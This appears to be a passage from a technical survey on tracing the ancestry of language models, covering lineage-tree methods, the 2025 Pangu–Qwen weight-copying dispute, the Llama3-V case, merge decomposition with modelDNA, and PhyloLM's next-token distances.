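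The label matters less if users know which model is the base, because once the links between models are right, every arrow points away from the base. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, provide evidence that the distances between language models' weights are enough to find the links. They built 25 trees of seven or nine models by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models with LoRA. Connecting the models by these distances recovered every parent–child link in all 25 trees. They used this result only as a reference point for a method that doesn't need weights, and they did not test whether kurtosis gave the right directions.

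MoTHer also assumes that every model has one parent, which excludes merges, and that the parent is in the collection. If two siblings are in the collection without their parent, the algorithm may make one the parent of the other, because it must connect models in the same family. Ogawa and colleagues also explicitly assume, for their own method, that no intermediate generation is missing.

### Regularities in real repositories

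In *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, the first version of *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) tried to recover family trees from models that other people had uploaded. Their atlas is a map of models with arrows from parents to children, in which a merged model can have several parents. They tested their method on three families from Hugging Face, using the uploaders' own records as the answer key. They compared it with MoTHer and with a rule that ignores the weights and assigns every model the parent with the most known children.

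| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B family | Llama-3.2-1B family | Stable Diffusion 2 family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same parent for every model | 15.0% | 25.0% | 36.8% |
| MoTHer | 32.8% | 19.3% | 50.5% |
| Atlas method | 78.9% | 80.4% | 85.1% |

MoTHer did far worse here than on the trees its developers made, and on the Llama family it did worse than the rule that ignores the weights. One reason is that real repositories contain many copies, because users re-upload popular models unchanged or quantized at several levels of precision. A fine-tune is then almost exactly as far from its true parent as from each copy of that parent, so distance can't identify the parent.

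Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues found that 99.41% of quantized models in more than 400,000 documented relationships have no children, and they used this pattern to solve much of the problem. Developers usually prefer to build on the full-precision original because it performs better. The atlas method therefore never accepts a quantized model as a parent. It identifies quantized models by their low-precision number format, which is more reliable than the uploader's label. Without this rule, accuracy on the Llama family fell from 80.4% to 36.6%. The method also rules out exact duplicates as parents, except for one copy. The duplicate rule improved accuracy on the two language-model families, but accuracy on Stable Diffusion was higher without it, at 88.8%.

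The atlas method determines direction from upload dates instead of kurtosis. In 99.73% of the documented pairs, the parent appeared on Hugging Face before the child. The method processes the models in upload order and searches for each one's parent among the earlier ones. All three families tested are recent enough for Hugging Face to have logged their real upload dates.

Dates also help distinguish two patterns that are hard to tell apart by distance alone. In a "fan", a developer trains several models from the same parent with slightly different settings and uploads them all. If the settings barely differ, the runs can change the weights in nearly the same direction, leaving the siblings closer to one another than to their parent, and the right-angle argument fails. A "snake" is a series of snapshots that a developer saves during a single training run, each the parent of the next.

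To distinguish snakes from fans, the atlas method looks at a model's five nearest neighbours by weight. In a snake, the neighbours closest in weight are also the closest in time, because the weights keep moving as training continues. In a fan, closeness in weight and closeness in time are less correlated. If the correlation is high, the method chooses the nearest earlier model as the parent; otherwise it chooses the oldest of the neighbours. Removing this rule lowered performance by 13 percentage points on Stable Diffusion and by about 4 on each of the other families. However, the cutoff for a high correlation is the 60th percentile within each family, so the rule divides the models in roughly fixed proportions even if a family consists almost entirely of fans.

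The atlas method also drops the exact Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm, which could not find a valid tree for the Stable Diffusion family. It instead chooses parents one model at a time, which always gives an answer and allows for merges. Switching back to Chu-Liu/Edmonds on the two language-model families lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, so the choice of algorithm explains little of the gap with MoTHer.

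MoTHer is also fast. It can compare models using just 100 neurons from each, with little loss of accuracy. Once the distances between models are known, working out the parents of 10,000 models takes about 19 seconds.

The test scores the method against uploaders' records, which can be wrong, so it can count a correctly identified parent as an error. To keep the downloads manageable, the researchers also kept at most three childless models under any one parent, so the test families are much less crowded than the real ones. The method takes the parents of merges from their documentation and can't detect undocumented merges from the weights.

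Outside such a test, missing ancestors are a problem. Of the 33,870 base models that Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues identified on Hugging Face, 1,612 were no longer there. One was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was still listed as the parent of 3,038 other models. The researchers put it back into the atlas by hand. An algorithm with only the surviving weights would have had to attach those models elsewhere.

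Small error rates also add up along a lineage. Among 314,000 documented models, more than 96% of vision models were one step from their base, compared with only 55% of language models. More than 5% of language models were at least five steps away. If each arrow has an 80% chance of being right and errors are independent, a lineage of five arrows is entirely right only about a third of the time.

### Similar scores among relatives

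Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues also used their atlas to test whether related models perform alike. The family descended from Mistral-7B had about 17,500 models, but only 300 had a reported score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They predicted each score from the average of the model's five nearest relatives, counting steps in the family graph. The predictions were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a baseline that ignored the graph, and their correlation with the reported scores was 0.885.

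Inheritance would produce this resemblance, but near relatives may also resemble one another because their developers used the same fine-tuning data. The researchers also had a language model extract the scores from the model cards and did not retest the models. A child whose card was copied from its parent's would therefore have the same score as its parent, even if fine-tuning had changed its answers.

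## The Pangu and Qwen dispute of 2025

Researchers mostly test lineage methods on models whose parents they already know. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI used one to publicly accuse Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group based its argument on the weights alone.

### The accusation and the denial

Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. Its blocks contain many small MLPs, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Qwen2.5-14B is a dense model, which uses all of its about 14 billion weights for every token. In upcycling, developers turn a dense model into a mixture of experts by keeping its attention matrices, copying its MLPs to make the experts, and training the result further. HonestAGI accused Huawei of upcycling Qwen2.5-14B while claiming to have trained Pangu Pro MoE from scratch.

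Huawei released the model on 30 June, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. HonestAGI posted its paper on GitHub on 4 July, and Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab also pointed to innovations in the architecture and said that this was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* adds that the lab acknowledged using open-source code but said it had properly licensed and marked it.

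Only the statement that Huawei trained from scratch contradicts the accusation, and outsiders can't check that claim without training logs or an early snapshot of the weights. The remark about code concerned a side issue. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, reported that Huawei's code contained a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team, but a developer can run someone else's code and still train from random weights. The statements about chips and architecture are also compatible with the accusation, since Huawei could have upcycled Qwen on its own chips and arranged the experts in a new way.

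Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone build on the model if they keep its notices. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether Huawei had described its model honestly.

HonestAGI's repository soon vanished from GitHub, though The Decoder found a copy on the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The GitHub user sweetsky123 re-uploaded the repository and wrote in the new copy, *LLM-Fingerprint*, that the original had "inexplicably disappeared". Neither The Decoder nor sweetsky123 says who removed it. The user closed the copy to further changes on 31 July.

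Little is known about the accusers. According to zhangxinyue, the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The re-uploaded page mentions messages from people who said they worked on Pangu and confirmed the accusation, but it says nobody could verify their identities. Ownership also complicates the press coverage, since *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* notes that Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article.

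### How the fingerprint works

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), the version of the paper that HonestAGI published under six names, describes the method in full. The method uses the query, key, value and output matrices from the attention block in each layer. The researchers avoided the MLPs because upcycling can alter them directly.

For each type of matrix, the calculation has three steps:

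1. Compute the standard deviation of the weights in every layer's matrix. This gives one number per layer, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average.
2. Normalize the resulting curve by subtracting its mean and dividing by its own standard deviation. This removes differences in overall scale.
3. Compute the correlation between the two models' curves. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its curve by interpolation first.

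In an invented example, three models have four layers each. Model X's query matrices have standard deviations of 0.020, 0.024, 0.028 and 0.024, and model Y's are half as large. After normalization, both curves are −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0, so their correlation is 1. Model Z's standard deviations are 0.030, 0.034, 0.034 and 0.030, which become −1, 1, 1 and −1. Its correlation with X is 0.71, even though the curves are alike only in that both are low in the first layer and high in the third.

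The fingerprint ignores the order of the weights inside a matrix, so shuffling a model's hidden units would not change it. It also discards nearly all the information in the weights, because it reduces a matrix of millions of numbers to a single number.

The correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, with an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

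Yoon and colleagues also checked the method on documented descendants. The curves of Llama-3.1-70B barely changed when Nvidia fine-tuned it, and two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B kept their parent's pattern. The closest parallel to the alleged case is Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba upcycled from a dense model with 1.8 billion weights. Its attention curves stayed similar to that model's. These checks show that descendants usually match their parents, but they don't measure how often unrelated models match.

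### Could unrelated models match this well?

The range of 0.3 to 0.7 comes from models that mostly differ in maker, architecture and training. Within the Qwen family, correlations ran from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to natural variation among models that share infrastructure and methods. If so, a shared recipe alone can bring the correlation between two models close to 0.927, and a fair test would compare Pangu with independently trained models that used a recipe like Qwen's. They suggest that the curves capture "fundamental architectural characteristics" as well as training history.

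An ordinary p-value for the correlation would not solve this problem. The standard formula treats each layer as independent evidence, but the interpolation step assumes that the curves change smoothly from layer to layer. Two curves that both rise with depth will correlate strongly, just as the prices of two unrelated goods do when both rise over the years.

Other researchers later tested the fingerprint, with mixed results. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) report in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* that on LeaFBench, a benchmark of models with known origins, it found 99.2% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. But Tong and colleagues obtained 0.950 for two unrelated small models trained on the same code, which is higher than the figure for Pangu and Qwen. Yoon and colleagues do not guarantee their method for models with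 fewer than a billion weights, so such coincidences may be rarer among large models. Still, the fingerprint can fail when two models are trained in similar ways, and an average over a benchmark can hide such failures.

Other similarity measures have worse problems. One popular measure, CKA (centered kernel alignment), compares how two models' internal activations vary across the same inputs. *FNF* (2026), which proposes a different fingerprint, found that CKA gives high scores even to clearly unrelated models. Zhang and Goldstein obtained scores above 0.8 when comparing early layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have no common ancestor. They suggest that models trained on tens of trillions of tokens come to represent text in similar ways.

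A dishonest accuser could manufacture a match. *SELF* (2025) demonstrated this with the invariant terms of Zeng and colleagues, which depend partly on which tokens the tester chooses. Searching for favourable tokens raised the similarity between Llama 2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95%, without changing either model's weights. HonestAGI's fingerprint uses no input text, so it can't be manipulated this way, but its users still choose which matrices to compare and how to summarize them.

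Searching through many pairs creates a similar risk. Twelve models form 66 pairs. If each unrelated pair had a 1% chance of a striking match, and the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁶, or about 48%. For the 11 pairs that include Pangu, it would be about 10%. The risk is greater if HonestAGI noticed Qwen2.5-14B among the other models than if it already suspected that model.

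HonestAGI also reported similar curves for the MLPs and, after feedback from other developers, for the normalization weights and the query, key and value biases (constants added after each multiplication). The biases are suggestive because Qwen's models up to version 2.5 used them while most other open models had dropped them, but Huawei could have copied that design choice without copying any weights. sweetsky123 concedes that some unrelated models overlap in one or two types of matrix, but argues that Pangu has too many overlaps for coincidence. This argument is strong only if the overlaps are independent, and a shared recipe could produce all of them at once.

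### From a match to a probability

Like a p-value, a test's false-positive rate (the share of unrelated pairs it wrongly flags) is not the probability that a flagged pair is unrelated. That probability also depends on how common secret derivation is. If π is the share of suspects that really are derived, *s* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the false-positive rate, then

probability of derivation given a match = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

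Suppose, again with invented numbers, that investigators compare 1,000 new models with an older one, and 50 of them derive from it. The test detects 90% of these, or 45. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 9.5 of the 950 models that don't derive from the older one. The probability that a flagged model derives from it is then 45/54.5, or about 83%. The table varies the share of derived models and the false-positive rate, and keeps the detection rate at 90%.

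| False-positive rate (invented) | 1 in 20 suspects is derived | 1 in 200 suspects is derived |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 1% | 83% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% |

HonestAGI's comparison could not place Pangu in the bottom row. Even if none of the other 65 pairs had produced a false match, the actual false-positive rate could be nearly 5%. The pairs also reuse the same twelve models, so they provide less evidence than 65 independent pairs would.

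Estimating what share of models are derived, before any test, is a matter of judgement. Yoon and colleagues argue that US restrictions on chip supplies and the pressure to show off Ascend hardware gave Huawei a motive. A motive may justify a higher starting probability of derivation, but the paper goes much further. It alleges fabrication in Huawei's technical report and states that core contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct", although correlations between weights cannot show what anyone knew. Bin Adil and Aamir, who built modelDNA partly in response to this dispute, treat a false accusation as the worst error such a tool can make. Their tool therefore reports only that weights are "statistically consistent" with derivation.

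### A test on matching weights

In August 2025, the first version of Zhang and Goldstein's paper examined the same two models with a much more detailed test. The test starts with the embedding matrix, which represents each token as a row of numbers. In Qwen2.5-14B, each row has 5,120 positions, called channels. Pangu and Qwen have different vocabularies, but they share 101,486 tokens, about two thirds of each vocabulary.

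The test finds the rotation that best maps one model's rows for these tokens onto the other's. It then finds the one-to-one pairing of channels closest to this rotation and adds up how strongly the paired channels correspond. If the two models had identical embeddings with the channels reordered, the total would be 5,120. If they had started from independent random weights, the rotation would also be random, and any particular pairing would score close to zero.

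For *n* channels and a total of *c*, Zhang and Goldstein estimate that the p-value is at most about

*n*! × exp(−*c*²/2)

The factor *n*! is the number of possible pairings, so the formula already accounts for searching all of them. With 5,120 channels, the bound falls below 1 only when the total exceeds about 280. Pangu and Qwen scored 3,862, which gives a p-value with more than three million zeros after the decimal point. The test also found strong matches in the attention matrices and in the experts that every token passes through.

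That p-value is not a literal error rate, because the calculation assumes perfect arithmetic and a training algorithm that treats all directions alike, and neither assumption holds exactly. Zhang and Goldstein warn that rounding errors could in an extreme case halve the total. Even then, the formula would give a p-value with about 790,000 zeros after the decimal point, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure.

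The controls matter more because they address the explanations that HonestAGI's fingerprint left open. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 have similar architectures but different makers, and the test found no significant relationship between them. The researchers also trained four small models with the same architecture and settings, using two random seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed matched even when their data differed, but models with the same data and different seeds did not. This shows that models can share an architecture, settings and data without matching, although these models had only 291 million weights and trained on at most 12 billion tokens, far less than Pangu or Qwen.

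This is much stronger evidence than the 0.927. It directly conflicts with Huawei's statement, because it makes it very hard to believe that the two models started from independent random weights. A shared seed could explain the match, but the models differ in vocabulary and shape, so an initialization program would have assigned its random numbers differently in each. The test is symmetric, so it can't show which model came first. Zhang and Goldstein infer which model was derived from the other from the release dates, since Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B about nine months before Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE. The most plausible explanation is that Huawei's model reuses Qwen's weights.

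The paper lists the case under "comprehensive obfuscation" and describes the relationship as nearly a pure reordering of channels. Ordinary further training does not reorder channels, but it is impossible to tell from the weights who reordered them or why. The weights are also consistent with some of Huawei's claims. The company may have done a great deal of further training on Ascend chips, and its arrangement of the experts may be new.

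In July 2026, Bin Adil and Aamir wrote that the dispute had ended without a neutral party able to redo the calculations. Zhang's analysis is evidence against this claim. Huawei had published the weights, so outsiders could test them regardless of what happened to HonestAGI's repository.

### The Llama3-V case

A dispute in June 2024 ended more clearly. Three student developers had built Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images, and a GitHub user accused them of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese model. Zhang and Goldstein recount that the evidence included questions that asked for the modern characters corresponding to rare ancient Chinese inscriptions. Llama3-V could read inscriptions that MiniCPM's developers had trained their own model to read.

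Such a skill is good evidence because an independently trained model is very unlikely to have it. In the formula above, *f* is close to zero, so finding the skill supports a confident conclusion even when the starting probability is low. Most questions are far less useful. Zhang and Goldstein point out that models of different origins often give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts, so an accuser needs to know of something unusual the original model learned.

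Bin Adil and Aamir describe Llama3-V as substantially copied. Two of its developers apologized publicly within days and withdrew the model.

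## Reading the parents of a merged model from its weights

The accusations over Pangu and Llama3-V each involved a single source model. A merged model blends the weights of at least two parents, so its own weights may not closely match any of theirs. Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA to estimate how much each parent contributed.

### From trees to networks

Merging two models joins two branches of the family tree, which turns the tree into a network. A model in this network can have several parents, but it cannot be its own ancestor. Biologists draw similar networks for species that arose by hybridization. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues found that merging was about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models.

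An algorithm that returns a tree has to drop all but one of a merge's parents. MoTHer does this, and so does Ogawa and colleagues' method, published in November 2026. Ajibode and colleagues kept only the most downloaded parent of each merge, because counting a merge once per parent would have inflated their number of lineages. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some provenance methods also pick only the most similar candidate.

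The model that a tree algorithm picks may not even be a parent. Suppose three fine-tunes each moved a distance of 1 from their base, at right angles to each other. Their average is 0.58 from the base but 0.82 from each parent, so a search for the nearest relative would pick the base and make the merge a sibling of its own parents. Hugging Face's *Stemma* page, which describes a prototype for tracing merges, reports a real case in which a merge of two descendants of one base was 0.00068 from that base but 0.00082 and 0.00161 from its parents.

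In a small experiment, Horwitz and colleagues found both parents of merged models. They averaged each pair of three image models and fine-tuned the results. The merged models had cosine similarities of 0.19 to 0.98 with their true parents and almost exactly zero with the third model. But the three originals came from separate pretraining runs, which made the third model easy to rule out. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a popular merging toolkit, notes that simple averaging is not enough for models with different initializations. Most language-model merges therefore combine fine-tunes of one base. Such parents typically have cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another, so the merge closely resembles other fine-tunes of that base as well as its parents.

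### Sampling the same positions in every model

For a model with seven billion weights, modelDNA downloads 100 to 300 MB instead of the full 15 GB. Each model file starts with an index of its matrices, so the tool can request only the pieces it needs. It takes 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each matrix and computes their positions from a fixed seed and the matrix's role, layer number and size. It therefore samples two models of the same shape at identical positions, and the cosine between the samples estimates the cosine between the full matrices.

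The tool compares four kinds of measurement:

- the spread of the weights from layer to layer, which HonestAGI used against Pangu
- the normalization weights and biases
- the sampled weights themselves
- the 32 largest singular values of matrices in every fourth layer, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions

Singular values stay the same when someone reorders or rotates a matrix, a disguise that can defeat the direct comparisons.

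The tool combines the four measurements with a logistic model, which turns their weighted sum into a probability. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the logistic model to artificial models they had generated. When the tool can't compute one of the measurements, it uses the average from unrelated pairs instead. This lowers the probability for a true descendant, although Bin Adil and Aamir describe it as neutral.

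The tool has eight possible verdicts. It reports a match only at a probability of 0.90 or more, and labels a probability from 0.50 up to 0.90 suggestive but unresolved. If two bases from the same family both match and score within 0.03 of each other, it reports a tie. If bases from different families match, the verdict is "likely merge".

### How much the benchmark can prove

Bin Adil and Aamir chose 15 test models whose publishers had documented their parentage outside Hugging Face's base_model field, because the tool is meant to check that field. They scored 13 of these against eight candidate bases and added 107 "hard negatives", pairs of models from different families. All true pairs scored at least 0.94 and all false pairs at most 0.66, so there were no false positives. The correct base ranked first for all 13 models.

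These perfect results come from too few models to rule out substantial error rates. At 95% confidence, 13 correct answers out of 13 are consistent with a true success rate as low as 79%, and no errors in 107 pairs are consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 2.8%. These figures are optimistic, because the pairs reuse the same 21 models and Bin Adil and Aamir set the thresholds to produce no false positives on their benchmarks. The tool's database holds 37 bases, so even with a false-positive rate of 1%, an unrelated model would match at least one of them about 31% of the time if the errors were independent.

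The benchmark also leaves out the hardest distinctions. Zephyr-7B descends from version 0.1 of Mistral-7B, and the set of negative pairs excludes Zephyr-7B with version 0.3 because the two Mistral versions are related. For AlphaMonarch-7B, which has several merges in its ancestry, the correct answer was a Mistral base several generations back. Ranking the right base first is therefore much easier than finding a model's immediate parents.

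### Turning a merge into a regression

Because modelDNA samples the same positions from every model, the weighted average that produces a simple merge also holds for the samples:

*y* ≈ α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂ + …

Here *y* is the sample from the merged model, each *x* is the sample from a parent, and the α's are the proportions. There are about half a million sampled weights per matrix and only a few unknown proportions, so least squares, which minimizes the total squared error, looks like an easy way to find them.

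Other common recipes fit the same equation with varying accuracy. Task arithmetic adds multiples of the parents' fine-tuning changes to the base *b*, giving *b* + λ₁(*x*₁ − *b*) + λ₂(*x*₂ − *b*). This equals (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)*b* + λ₁*x*₁ + λ₂*x*₂, so the proportions sum to one if the base counts as a parent. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report on Thai and financial language models, rewrites an ordinary weighted average as the base plus weighted changes. Slerp moves from one parent to the other along an arc, which is almost a straight line when the parents are this close.

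DARE and TIES merges fit the equation less neatly. DARE randomly discards some of each parent's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it keeps 60%, a change of 0.3 becomes either 0.5 or 0, with an average of 0.3. When parents change a weight in opposite directions, TIES discards the changes that go against the dominant direction. Bin Adil and Aamir argue that both methods preserve the equation on average, but this is doubtful for TIES because it doesn't discard changes at random. *Stemma* also estimates proportions, and its average error was 0.0004 on one DARE merge but 0.126 on two TIES merges.

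Least squares on the raw samples is unreliable because the samples of parents that share a base are nearly collinear, meaning that they point in almost the same direction. For example, a developer might merge two fine-tunes of the same base, P and Q, in the proportions 70% P and 30% Q.

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| P | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Q | 10 | 11 | 10 |
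| Merge | 10.7 | 10.3 | 10 |

P and Q have a cosine similarity of 0.997. If noise raises the merge's third weight to 10.1, least squares with no restriction on the proportions gives 60% P, 20% Q and 21% base, which add up to 101%. The error of 0.1 shifts the estimate for each parent by 10 percentage points, even though neither parent had changed the third weight.

Requiring the proportions to add up to one prevents this. The base's share is then 1 − α₁ − α₂, and substituting this into the equation gives

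*y* − *b* ≈ α₁(*x*₁ − *b*) + α₂(*x*₂ − *b*)

Subtracting the base's weights removes what the models share and leaves only the changes made since the base. In the example, the merge's change is (0.7, 0.3, 0.1), P's is (1, 0, 0) and Q's is (0, 1, 0). The best fit is 70% P, 30% Q and no base. No combination of the parents' changes can reproduce the noise in the third weight, so it remains as error. Changes from separate fine-tuning runs are usually almost at right angles to each other, as they are here, so the proportions in real merges are usually well determined too.

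A close fit is poor evidence that a model is a merge, because nearly any mixture of the model's close relatives resembles it. modelDNA therefore computes the gain, which is the share of the best single candidate's error that the mixture removes. In the example, P alone leaves a squared error of 0.19 and the mixture leaves 0.01, so the gain is about 0.95.

According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the gain is near 1 for exact merges and about 0.4 for merges that were fine-tuned afterwards. It still reaches about 0.25 for a model that is only a sibling of the candidates, because the midpoint between two siblings is closer to the base than either sibling is. For example, if three siblings are each at distance 1 from the base, in directions at right angles to each other, the squared distance between any two is 2. The squared distance from one of them to the midpoint of the other two is 1.5, a quarter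 less. The tool calls a model a merge only if the gain is at least 0.30.

### Tests on published recipes

NeuralPipe-7B is a slerp merge of two Mistral fine-tunes, mixed in proportions that vary with depth. Hugging Face's *NeuralPipe-7B* page gives the recipe. In the attention matrices, the share of one parent, NeuralHermes, starts at 0 in the first layer, passes through 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, and ends at 1 in the last. In the MLP matrices, its share follows the opposite curve, from 1 to 0. modelDNA's layer-by-layer estimates correlated with the published curves at 0.999 for attention and 0.970 for the MLPs. The MLP estimate was visibly off only in the first layer, where the parents are nearly identical, so almost any proportions fit equally well.

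A single pair of proportions for the whole model was much less informative. The tool's overall estimate was 0.644 and 0.356, although both published curves average 0.5. Least squares gives more influence to the layers where the parents differ most, so the overall estimate can differ from the recipe's average. Many newer merges have no meaningful overall proportion either. *Darwin Family* (2026) describes a method that chooses a separate ratio for every matrix, and the method in *Assembly of Experts* (2025), used for DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, can be limited to selected matrices.

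Monarch-7B combines three parents with both DARE and TIES. Hugging Face's *Monarch-7B* page lists proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, with almost nothing for the base. The largest error was 0.011, but a guess of one third each would have been off by at most 0.033. modelDNA also got the order right, even though two parents' changes were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.987.

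The verdict on Monarch was nevertheless "ambiguous", because the gain was only 0.219. DARE's random discarding had added noise about as large as the fine-tuning changes, and no mixture of the parents can reproduce that noise. A threshold low enough to accept Monarch would also accept ordinary siblings, which typically score higher.

### When a parent is missing from the list

AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch and is not itself a merge. Given Monarch and two decoys as candidates, modelDNA assigned all of the weight to Monarch and correctly reported a single parent. When Bin Adil and Aamir left Monarch off the list and supplied older ancestors, the tool assigned 0.44 to one of AlphaMonarch's grandparents, which reflected Monarch's own ancestry rather than how AlphaMonarch was made.

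When a parent is missing from the candidates, the fit can also assign a share to an unrelated model. Suppose the candidates for the earlier merge of P and Q, without the noise, are P and an unrelated fine-tune R, whose weights are 10, 10 and 11. The proportions must still add up to one, so the best fit is 85% P and 15% R. R contributed nothing, but mixing it with P gives a model closer to the base, and therefore to the merge, than P alone. The gain is 0.25, so modelDNA would not call this a merge, but it would still display the proportions. Someone who looked only at the proportions could wrongly accuse R's developer of supplying part of the model.

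Users must supply the list of candidate parents. The initial scan suggests a merge only when it finds matches in different families, but most merges combine models from the same family. The scan correctly identified AlphaMonarch's family, for example, but did not detect the merges in the model's ancestry. Decomposition is therefore much better for testing a suspected set of parents than for discovering an unknown one.

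### Models with added layers

The "passthrough" merging method that Goddard and colleagues describe stacks whole layers from one or more models into a deeper one instead of averaging weights. Developers used it as the first step in making SOLAR-10.7B, which has 48 layers to its parent's 32. A layer in the upper part of such a model can come from a different depth in the parent, so layers with the same number in the two models may not share an origin.

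modelDNA does not search for the right alignment. It gave SOLAR the verdict "no match" and reported the difference in layer count. Bin Adil and Aamir had expected the tool to abstain on this model and had left it out of the 13 scored cases. The label is unfortunate, because readers could take it as evidence that SOLAR has no known parent, and the tool has a separate verdict for insufficient evidence. The problem is probably solvable, since Zhu and colleagues matched the blocks of a pruned Llama model to those of its deeper parent by comparing every block with every other.

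### Proportions of weights and inherited behaviour

Even correct proportions don't show how much of each parent's behaviour a merge inherited. Goddard and colleagues merged the medical model Meditron-7B with the chat version of Llama 2-7B and tested the merged models on three medical and three general benchmarks. The slerp merge scored higher than both parents on all six. On a test based on the US medical licensing exam, it scored 39.2, compared with 38.4 for Meditron and 35.9 for the chat model. A weighted average of the parents' scores could not have predicted this, because it always falls between them.

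## PhyloLM: a tree drawn from next-word choices

Nearly all the methods described so far need a model's weights, which companies do not release for most of the models behind their chatbots. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) needs only short pieces of text that a model writes. It applies a distance measure from population genetics and a tree-building algorithm from evolutionary biology to language models. The paper and its 2025 conference version cover 111 open models and 45 closed ones, which outsiders can use only through a company's interface.

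### Models as populations

Many genes come in several variants, called alleles. A population usually has a mixture of them, such as 80% of one allele and 20% of another. Geneticists compare two populations by choosing some genes and measuring how similar the mixtures are.

PhyloLM treats a model as a population, a prompt as a gene and the next token as an allele. If a model continues the prompt "I" with "like" 80% of the time and "prefer" 20% of the time, those percentages are the allele frequencies. Running the model once on a prompt is like examining one member of the population. PhyloLM compares only the start of each continuation, because once one model has written "I like" and another "I prefer", they are continuing different prompts.

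Let *P*₁(*a*|*g*) be the probability that model 1 continues prompt *g* with token *a*. The similarity between two models is

*S* = Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*) *P*₂(*a*|*g*) ÷ √(Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*)² × Σ *P*₂(*a*|*g*)²)

where each sum runs over all the prompts and all the tokens. This is the cosine similarity between two long lists of probabilities. It is 1 if the models have identical probabilities and 0 if they never choose the same token. The distance is *D* = −log *S*, which is 0 for identical models and has no upper limit.

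For example, suppose two models each choose between two tokens on two prompts.

| Prompt and token | Model 1 | Model 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, first token | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Prompt 1, second token | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Prompt 2, first token | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Prompt 2, second token | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The products add up to 1.06. The squared probabilities add up to 1.68 for model 1 and 1.02 for model 2, and the square root of 1.68 × 1.02 is about 1.31. So *S* is 1.06/1.31, or about 0.81, and *D* is about 0.21.

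Prompts on which the models are confident count for more. A prompt adds 1 to a model's sum of squares if the model always gives the same token, but only 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten tokens.

### Choosing and sampling the prompts

A useful prompt allows some variation, but not too much. Yax and colleagues give the example of "May the force be with", which every model would complete with "you", so it can't be used to tell models apart. A prompt so open that no two models ever agree is equally useless. The researchers therefore took lines from two datasets, one of mathematical web pages and one of programming problems, and cut each line off at a random point between the 20th and the 100th character. They chose recent test data, hoping the models had not memorized it.

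Models also divide text into tokens differently. After "The president of the US is Joe", one model may produce "Biden" as a single token and another may produce "Bi" and then "den". Comparing only the first tokens would count these as different answers. PhyloLM instead has each model generate at least four tokens and compares the first four characters, which are "Bide" in both cases. However, this method counts some different answers as the same, such as "computer" and "complete", which both begin with "comp".

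Outsiders usually can't see a closed model's probabilities, so PhyloLM estimates them by running each prompt many times. Too few runs make models look less similar than they are. Suppose a model has ten equally likely continuations for every prompt, and someone compares it with itself. With one run per prompt, the two sets of answers agree on a tenth of the prompts, so *S* is about 0.1 instead of 1. With 32 runs, *S* is about 0.78, and with 128 it is about 0.93.

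To choose the numbers of prompts and runs, Yax and colleagues compared estimates from smaller samples with one that used 2,048 prompts, each run 128 times. They settled on 128 prompts run 32 times each, or 4,096 short queries per model. They estimate that this takes about a tenth as many tokens as MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. With these settings, a similarity score typically varied by about 0.04 from one set of prompts to another. They measured this on only five small OpenAI models, to limit the cost, so the variation could be larger for other models.

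### Neighbour joining on four models

PhyloLM turns the distances into a tree by neighbour joining, a method biologists have used since 1987. The algorithm repeatedly joins two models at a new branching point, then treats that point as a single item. Always joining the closest pair would often be wrong, because a heavily fine-tuned model is far from every other model, including its sibling.

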